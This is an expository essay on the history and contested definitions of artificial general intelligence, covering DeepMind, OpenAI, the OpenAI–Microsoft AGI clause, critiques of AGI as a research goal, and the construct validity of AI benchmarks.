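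Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", was bound to annoy colleagues. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* recounts that Goertzel emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel saw two problems with that term. It implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed rude to their makers and untrue of a chess program like Deep Blue. Philosophers also used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new name had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel didn't love the name, and pointed out that no real intelligence is totally general.

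These researchers objected to what "AI" had come to mean. According to a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the term by then covered chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping malls, and the group wanted to return to the ambition of the Dartmouth proposal. McCarthy had made a similar complaint about chess in 1997, but he had proposed changing tournament rules, while Goertzel's circle built separate institutions. They held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, started an annual conference in Memphis in 2008, and launched a journal in 2009. These gave people outside the mainstream somewhere to publish and meet, though not much money. The circle's largest effect on the field probably came through Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

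### Definitions that disagree

Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in 2007. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

Here *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give the agent observations and rewards. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates *μ*. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

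Suppose there are only two environments, a copying game that takes 2 bits to describe and a maze that takes 4. (Real descriptions would be far longer.)

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying game, *K* = 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Maze, *K* = 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.2375, and agent B scores 0.6/4 + 1.0/16 = 0.2125. A ranks as more intelligent, although B has the better plain average, because A is better at the simpler game. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language that describes the maze in 2 bits and the copying game in 4, A scores about 0.106 and B about 0.288, so the order reverses. Nobody can calculate a real system's true score either, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

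The formula gives researchers a direction but no endpoint. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter. They treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need for an exact AGI threshold. They use "AGI" informally to mean a system that reaches the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a threshold for AGI, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Small changes in wording can change this threshold greatly. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as performing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. The charter's wording isn't limited to cognitive tasks, so it could include plumbing and nursing, and it requires systems to do better than people, whereas Fortune's version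 only requires them to do as well.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how general it is. Their five performance levels are "emerging" (roughly equal to an unskilled person), "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". A competent AGI does at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that drafts contracts is therefore compared with people who can draft contracts, which is a stricter test than a comparison with all adults. Genewein and colleagues cite the competent level as their own threshold but describe it as "median human-level", which is easier to reach if it includes people without the skill.

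*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with a well-educated adult. It used ten areas from a psychological theory of human abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and long-term memory storage, each worth a tenth of the total score.

| Definition | What it requires | How language models of 2023 did |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No threshold; more reward in more environments is better | Nobody can compute the score |
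| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Failed |
| *Levels of AGI* | Five levels, from emerging to superhuman | ChatGPT was an "emerging" AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | GPT-4 scored 27 percent |

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are independent. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were barely articulate but general.

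Much stronger machines could also meet one definition and not the other. A program might do most jobs better than employees do, but form no lasting memories and have to read its own notes before each task. It would satisfy OpenAI's charter but could not score above 90 percent on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A program with an educated adult's abilities in all ten areas could score 100 percent, but if it acted only when somebody told it what to do next, it might not be autonomous enough for the charter.

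### DeepMind and a single program for many games

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence". Legg's statements at the time suggest he meant it. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, when DeepMind had no product and little publicity, he gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century.

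DeepMind's best-known early work was on Atari video games. In a 2013 paper, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues aimed to build a single neural network that could learn to play as many of the games as possible. The network took the screen image as input and trained by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as its reward. The researchers tested the program on seven games, using the same design and learning method for each. It beat earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. By 2015 they had extended the work to 49 games.

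This choice was partly a matter of convenience. Video games take little computing power to run and produce a score automatically, researchers in Canada had already published a set of Atari games for testing general agents, and Hassabis had worked as a game designer. But convenience does not explain why one program had to play all the games, and of DeepMind's early decisions, this one shows the influence of the AGI goal most clearly. IBM had built Deep Blue for chess alone, and a program tailored to a particular Atari game would have scored higher in it. DeepMind's single agent was close to what Legg and Hutter had described in 2007, except that it collected rewards in a few dozen games instead of every possible environment.

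Profit is a poor explanation for the Atari work. The founders did profit when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and investors may have bet on such a sale. But DeepMind kept its goal under an owner with more immediate uses for its staff, and it lost £477 million in 2019. Google could afford that loss as a long-term investment in valuable technology. We can't tell from its spending whether its managers believed in AGI or just wanted to keep good researchers away from competitors.

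### OpenAI and the turn to language models

OpenAI was founded partly in reaction to DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later through a lawsuit. It is better evidence of his motives than a mission statement because he wrote it in private before the organisation existed, although he was also appealing to a rich man known to worry about Google. The launch announcement that December set the goal of advancing AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders chose a non-profit, which suggests that making money was not their only motive.

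Recruits also gave up some money, though they were still well paid. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016 and said he had turned down offers several times larger. Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, told *Wired* that rival companies had offered two or three times his market value. Both men may have cared about AGI, but the freedom to publish and the chance to work with each other would also explain their choice.

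At first OpenAI, like DeepMind, concentrated on games. In 2016 it released Universe, a platform for training and measuring an AI's "general intelligence" on games, websites and other software. It then spent years on the team game Dota 2, and its program beat the world champions in 2019. Meanwhile a small group was training language models on ever more text. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. Between the two, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of scaling laws, which found that a language model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly and predictably as the model, its training data and the computing power grew. Laboratories could now estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

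To pay for this work, OpenAI set up a company in 2019 whose investors could earn a limited profit. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but "that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. OpenAI named a real alternative here and gave the goal of AGI as its reason for rejecting it, which is rare in this history. However, this was a public statement meant to please a partner, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 less than a year later.

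DeepMind shared OpenAI's goal and had at least as much computing power, but it continued to emphasise games and scientific problems such as protein structure, and published its first very large language model, Gopher, only in December 2021. The goal of AGI therefore didn't determine the choice of language models. Google proper had invented the Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, and used it to improve search, which suited its business. It also trained a text model several times larger than GPT-2 in 2019, so belief in AGI wasn't necessary to build large models either. At OpenAI, the goal seems to have made an enormous bet on a general text predictor look reasonable before anyone knew what customers would pay for. Once ChatGPT had attracted millions of users in late 2022, profit alone could explain building larger models.

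### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the term AGI legal force. According to Huxiu, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to protect the promise in OpenAI's charter to benefit humanity. It let Microsoft profit from OpenAI's work up to that point, on the reasoning that AGI itself was too important for one company to own. The contract did not clearly define AGI. In 2023 the partners added a financial trigger, based on whether a system could generate around $100 billion in profits.

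That sum is easier to check than intelligence but doesn't measure it. A narrow program might earn $100 billion if it had a monopoly, and a machine that could do any job might earn much less if competitors had one too.

The power to declare AGI was worth money. Fortune describes it as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a 27 percent stake and access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. According to OpenAI's summary of the terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Lockwood notes that Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until that verification or 2030, whichever came first.

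This arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies announced that their definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On April 27 they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", subject to a cap. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the industry, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* both interpreted this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

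A contract can use a vague term as long as it names someone to apply it. OpenAI's board had that role at first, and the panel of experts later had to confirm the board's decision. Neither arrangement required the two companies to agree on what intelligence is. But as the sums grew and the technology improved, not knowing when the payments would stop became a bigger problem, and the companies eventually chose a date. There is good evidence that the clause affected negotiations and the division of money, but the contract terms contain no evidence that it changed which models OpenAI built.

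### Claims of arrival

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Huxiu reports that when one asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or spiritual concept. A year earlier, the same announcement could have led to a dispute over billions of dollars under that agreement.

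Brockman said elsewhere, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, went further and said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. NVIDIA sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so Huang has an obvious interest in the claim.

The society, which Goertzel chairs, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which, like OpenAI's charter, measures machines by the jobs they can do. Astra did extremely well on some recent tests, such as the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (97.6 percent) and one set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games (nearly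 full marks), but it scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Astra had no direct results on several other proposed tests. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

It also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of several. Within days of the claims, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. "OpenAI's AI" is therefore a collection of programs, whereas nearly all the definitions of AGI concern a single machine.

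OpenAI's own leaders gave different answers. Shortly before the release, Altman had said that the company was not quite there, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put progress towards AGI at 80 percent. Huxiu argues that such disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, since the dispute would disappear if it had, but people who use different definitions will go on disagreeing however capable the machines become. In Musser's interviews, two early AGI researchers apply standards that a machine could fail while still meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and thinks that it lacks a creative spark.

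### Superintelligence as the next goal

AI companies began to aim beyond AGI before anybody announced that it had been achieved. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". By August 2026 the world's leading laboratories were making the same shift, according to Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*. The shift was consistent with the views of the people who had popularised the term AGI. They had always expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

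Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a machine that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The authors chose 2010 so that the experts could not build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. They considered but rejected a stricter definition, under which adding a large group of people to the machine would make practically no difference to the result.

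Their report describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Groups of agents are a much more obvious thing to study if the standard to beat is a corporation or a whole research field than if it is a single person. Better hardware and more spending also help all four routes. The authors estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. They don't assume that ability will keep pace, and they discuss obstacles such as diminishing returns from research.

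In September 2026 Google DeepMind founded an institute to debate these matters. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, describes it as asking what comes after AGI, from safety to how people will share in economic growth. In an essay for the institute that November, Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, wrote that the period beyond AGI was moving "from philosophical speculation to empirical research and governance questions". AGI had moved in a similar way since 2002, when Goertzel feared that a book called "Real AI" would be too controversial. Like AGI, the new goal is hard to define. At the far end of the continuum, Genewein and colleagues place an ideal agent that would earn the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula, but no computer can run it.

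## The case against AGI as the field's common goal

By 2025 the ambition that Goertzel's circle had kept alive on the margins of AI was the stated aim of some of the field's richest companies. That year sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profits asked their colleagues to give it up. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, do not argue that AGI is impossible. They think it is a bad way to decide what to work on. Their argument has four premises:

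1. AI researchers help to decide what AI is for, so they should have good scientific, engineering or social reasons for their goals.
2. Six faults, which the authors call traps, make it harder to choose goals for good reasons.
3. Talk of AGI makes all six faults worse.
4. Better definitions of AGI would not go far enough to repair the damage.

They conclude that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's common goal and pursue many specific goals instead.

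Most of the argument depends on the third premise. The authors say that AGI "aggravates" the faults, which is weaker than saying it causes them, and several of their own examples have nothing to do with AGI. If a fault would be just as bad without AGI as a goal, dropping that goal won't fix it.

### The six traps

An illusion of consensus arises when people use the same word and assume that they share a goal. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025), a co-author's restatement of the argument, illustrates this with a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They began by describing a machine that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio thinks the second description would fit a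 calculator.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that such a shift in wording moved experts' median date by more than 69 years, when a survey asked about the full automation of labour instead of a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. Disputes over meaning aren't unique to AGI, since people also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, but the term probably makes the problem worse for the public. Specialists seem less easily misled. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who work on language software, 58 percent agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field, and the report called the subject "a known controversy".

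Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "supercharging bad science" to mean that a vague goal encourages the vague concepts and loose experiments already common in AI. One of their examples is a 2022 paper in which Fei and colleagues treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual setting as evidence of "imagination". The critics object that this borrows an everyday word without asking whether the model has anything like the human faculty. They also object that researchers try things to see what happens and then write up the results as if they had tested a hypothesis. But Herrmann and colleagues, whom they cite for this, make the same criticism of most empirical machine learning. A team improving a spam filter can make this mistake too, so the pursuit of AGI is probably not its main cause. To check, one could compare papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't, counting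 how many in each group state a hypothesis that could have failed, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues did not do this.

The third trap is presuming value-neutrality, or presenting a goal as purely technical when it depends on a view of what matters. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, which gives simple environments the most weight, although people might care much more about a complicated one, such as a hospital ward. Psychologists have had the same dispute about human intelligence for decades, which suggests that any attempt to score intelligence has this problem. Narrow goals can hide value judgements too. The designers of a program that predicts which defendants will commit another crime must decide which errors are worse, and calling the goal "accuracy" hides that decision.

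In a goal lottery, people adopt goals because of money, circumstances or luck, regardless of the goals' merits. OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work is an example, because it reduces scientific and social questions to an economic measure. The paper's historical example supports its case less well. For decades researchers neglected neural networks, the more general approach, while industry funded modest, specialised expert systems. The return of neural networks was also partly luck, because suitable chips had become available. Incentives and hardware had therefore distorted the choice of goals well before anyone used the term AGI.

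Generality debt is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. It builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. Salvaggio mentions experts who accept rising energy use now in the hope that AGI will provide a solution to the climate crisis. This problem seems to depend on the goal of AGI, since people would have little reason to delay climate decisions for a narrow tool such as a spam filter. Generality also makes testing harder. Engineers test a pump under the conditions in which people will use it, but a machine meant to work everywhere has no standard conditions. That difficulty would remain if researchers abandoned AGI, because companies already sell language models for thousands of unrelated uses.

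The last trap, normalized exclusion, is the habit of leaving most people and most disciplines out when the field sets its goals. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say about AGI, although its proponents mostly expect it to transform work. The cost of computing keeps others out, as even leading universities have only a fraction of the computing power that large companies use. Yet the paper's most shocking case involves a narrow product, image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015 and was still doing so more than eight years later. Exclusion matters more with AGI, because a company that promises a machine for everybody's work affects far more people than one that sorts photographs. It is less clear that the company would consult more of those people if it had a smaller goal.

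### Many specific goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to have more goals, each specific enough for outsiders to judge whether researchers have reached it. They want computing power spread across several approaches, and they want users, data workers, researchers from other disciplines and affected communities to help choose the goals. They accept that a single shared goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be for climate change, but think a research field shouldn't start by assuming it needs one.

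Unlike "progress towards AGI", a specific goal lets everyone see whether a project has failed, and lets people outside AI research judge whether the goal was worth choosing. A hospital project, for instance, might aim to halve the number of dangerous drug combinations that doctors prescribe. Prescription records would show whether it had succeeded, and a pharmacist who had never trained a neural network could say whether the target was worthwhile.

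The paper also answers the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. The authors credit *Levels of AGI* with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and they concede that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that "intelligence" and "generality" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have an overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

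This last suggestion is weak because "benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as AGI, and people with opposite plans can all claim to be doing it. OpenAI, for example, pursues AGI and already promises in its charter to benefit humanity. The paper has a partial answer, since there are established ways to test whether a tool helps its users, such as patients or students. But those methods work because the researcher has already picked a specific tool and specific people.

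The claimed conflict between AGI and specific goals is also weaker in practice than in theory. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of researchers cited AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of how a specialised system can speed up science. AlphaFold came from DeepMind, whose founders had set out to "solve intelligence". A rich company can fund both kinds of goal, but a university department or a small country may have to choose.

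### Clear from afar, vague close up

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to a destination that is clear from afar and vague close up. A driver leaving Paris for the Alps needs to know the direction but not exactly where the Alps begin, which becomes hard to say only when the driver gets close. If AGI is like this, today's disagreements over its definition may simply result from people getting closer to it, and they don't show that the goal was meaningless.

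Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses much the same picture to reach the opposite conclusion in *The term AGI is almost useless*. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s the term usefully distinguished a general machine from the narrow programs of the time, and a more precise definition wasn't needed. Now that existing systems meet some definitions and fail others, people who use the term may mean different things by it. Toner doesn't object to all fuzzy concepts, and notes that love and justice are fuzzy too.

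Both can be right, because they are judging different uses. A vague goal was enough for DeepMind in 2010, when it had to choose between one program for many games and a separate program for each. A contract or safety rule that takes effect when AGI is reached needs a more precise one. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. At the time, however, Microsoft could still have lost its rights to OpenAI's later technology because its contract tied them to such a declaration, even though the declaration would not have changed the technology itself.

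### The record of general methods

Defenders of AGI can also point to the success of general methods. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods which make good use of computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge, in fields including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. AlphaZero fits this pattern. If the pattern continues, a researcher with a narrow goal may spend years on a specialised program that a general one then overtakes.

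General learning methods can produce specialized systems. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and AlphaFold applied general learning techniques to one problem in biology. These successes support learning from data over writing rules by hand, and a researcher can accept that lesson without wanting AGI.

Language models are better evidence for the defenders. One model can now translate, summarise, write code and prove theorems, tasks that used to need separate programs built by separate teams. Anyone who planned in 2015 to improve machine translation and nothing else would have missed the approach that improved it most. This is a good reason to fund some work on general systems, but it doesn't establish how much to fund or what people should use the systems for.

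### What AI researchers said

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field by 24 experienced researchers, along with a survey of 475 people. About 67 percent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Critics of AGI soon used two of the survey's results to support their arguments.

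According to the report, 76 percent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, and 77 percent prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI". *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that the other 23 percent favoured direct pursuit, so the question apparently offered only two options.

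The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. People could choose which of the 17 themes to answer questions about. About 55 percent took the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent may describe far fewer than 475 people. The question about goals also made people choose between compatible options, because someone could want to build AGI and want an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that people mean different things by AGI, so those who rejected it may have rejected different things. Other answers suggest that most respondents did not want to stop research. The Decoder reports that 70 percent opposed pausing it until safety mechanisms were in place. Respondents also favored public control of any AGI that a private company developed, with 82 percent in support.

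In 2025, experts disagreed widely even about a much more precise question: whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes another survey from that year, in which a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at only 30 percent. The results of 2026 favour the optimists. In the AGI Society's comparison, GPT-6 Astra came close to full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and, in one set-up, on ARC-AGI-3, although it scored less than half on AutomationBench.

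Such scores should make anyone less confident that current approaches will soon stall. They don't prove the 76 percent wrong, because there is no agreed test for AGI and "scaling up current AI approaches" is vague. Most respondents who answered a related question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. If a neural network wrote a proof and a symbolic program checked it, both camps could cite the result as evidence for their view.

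Even a perfect forecast would not settle what researchers ought to aim for. A government may be sure it can build a faster airliner and still prefer to spend the money on railways. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, add that disputes over whether AGI will transform society rest largely on beliefs about history and how technology develops. AI researchers have no special authority on those subjects, which is a reason to ask historians and economists as well.

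### AGI and the authority of companies

The political version of the criticism is that the goal of AGI serves to justify the authority of the companies pursuing it. If AGI is certain to come and will remake society, and if only a few companies can build it, those companies begin to look like the natural choice to govern it.

Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* tries to show how this works in Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that asks how a text's wording and omissions relate to the position of its author. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and Amodei's about 10,000, and they differ greatly in tone. Barkett found four moves in both:

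- Each author steps outside the hype before adding to it. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubled human lifespan.
- They make AGI look like the next stage of history. Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, which hides the investment decisions behind it.
- They admit risks without letting the risks change the conclusion. Altman raises the loss of jobs and answers that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
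- They leave their companies' commercial interests out. Neither mentions competitors or revenue, though the future they describe needs companies like theirs to build it.

Barkett argues that rivals have reasons to present themselves differently, so the shared pattern probably reflects the position of the two companies and not just their leaders' personalities. Two essays are weak evidence for this. Barkett grants that imitation or common market pressures may explain part of the likeness, and that there was no comparable company to use as a negative case. Amodei also worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, so the two authors did not develop their views independently. Amodei writes about "powerful AI", not AGI. If he follows the same pattern without the word, then persuading researchers to drop the word would do little to limit his company's authority.

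Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* why the promise of AGI can last so long. Ordinary hype rises quickly and often ends in disappointment, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now. Promoters of a vague technology can also change its description and carry on, whereas the makers of a new kind of insulin that fails can't easily say they meant something else. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies long before they make a profit, have good reason to keep this belief going.

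The theory fits the years when AGI was a distant prospect better than it fits 2026. Altman's promise of an internal AGI by the end of the year has a deadline, and investors can judge the companies by the products they already sell. The theory still applies to the parts of the promise of AGI that nobody can test, such as the claim that it will benefit everyone.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends the criticism to AI safety, arguing that warnings of human extinction and promises of abundance both reinforce the image of an all-powerful AI. They may have that effect on the public, but this does not settle whether the warnings are correct, since a company can profit from a real danger.

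## Benchmarks as stand-ins for general intelligence

A research team can't tell from week to week whether it has come closer to AGI, but it can check whether its model answers more test questions correctly. Benchmarks therefore guide much of the daily work in AI, as ratings once did in computer chess. Whether that work also advances the goal of AGI depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the concept for qualities such as personality, which nobody can measure directly.

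### From a goal to a number

To turn a broad goal into a number, benchmark designers choose tasks, decide which people to compare the machine with, set a rule for scoring answers, and rank machines by their scores. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school math word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

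In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how carefully researchers take these steps. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language model benchmarks, which left 2,189 papers. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445. About 78 percent of these papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53 percent gave any evidence that the test measured that quality.

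Benchmark developers often chose tasks for convenience. About 12 percent of the benchmarks took all their tasks from easily available data, and another 27 percent took some of them from such data. An exam that forbids calculators, for example, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on a benchmark that reuses the exam and still fail with larger numbers. A model may also have been trained on the questions. When other researchers gave models new questions similar to those in GSM8K, scores dropped significantly.

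Only a third of the papers compared models with people. Such comparisons depend on which people are chosen, as do definitions of AGI. A fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, so they also tested formatting, which nobody meant to test, and a model that solved the problem but misplaced a bracket could get no credit. Only 16 percent of the papers estimated uncertainty or ran a statistical test. This matters for rankings because, as *Position* (2026) points out, the order of models often depends on the test set, and random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement.

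The review also has weaknesses. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, although companies build most of the leading models.

### Can a finite test measure general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything. After walking through a room for carrots and a hall for tall things, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues think that calling a benchmark a test of general ability is like claiming that the museum contains everything. Every dataset is finite, and somebody assembled it in a particular place for a particular purpose, so it can't represent vision or language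 in general. Raji and colleagues set AGI aside, but if no dataset can represent language in general, it is hard to see how one could represent intelligence in general.

One of their two main cases is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018. Its creators wanted to encourage programs that could use their knowledge of English across many tasks. They asked colleagues for ideas, got 30 proposals and cut these to eight or nine tasks, largely for practical reasons such as licences, awkward formats and too little room for programs to improve. In each task, a program had to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences, for instance by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The selection was not based on a theory of language understanding, and the tasks did not properly cover negation or the way context changes what a speaker means.

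SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, added tasks that involved answering questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. In January 2021, Microsoft's model DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE's eight tasks, all in written English, and the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

A finite test can support broad conclusions if it samples a known population. Pollsters can learn something about millions of people by questioning a thousand because they know which population they are sampling. No list exists of everything people do with language, so GLUE could not be a fair sample of it. A benchmark for one well-defined job, such as sorting insurance claims, can avoid this problem, and Raji and colleagues recommend such benchmarks. For broader questions they prefer other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing one of its parts to see what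 changes.

But a benchmark with weak construct validity can still be a useful guide to progress. BERT, an early language model, first showed its strength on GLUE, and its successors turned out to be useful for far more than classifying sentences. Anyone who had ignored GLUE for that reason would have been slow to notice how capable these models were becoming.

### Monoculture and its other causes

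Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that benchmarks have made AI a monoculture, in which most researchers work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and mainly try to make the networks larger. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers largely set their own agenda and judged one another's work through peer review. After that approach produced disappointing results, the American government steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.

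Speech recognition and translation were the first fields to adopt shared benchmarks. According to Raji and colleagues, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA promoted a system with shared training data, competing teams and a neutral referee to score them. Researchers could then compare results every hour instead of twice a year. Koch and Peterson criticize this system for scoring accuracy but not whether anyone could explain a method or afford to run it. Larger networks reliably improved accuracy, so "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods", as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes them. Use of rival methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks declined quickly after about 2014.

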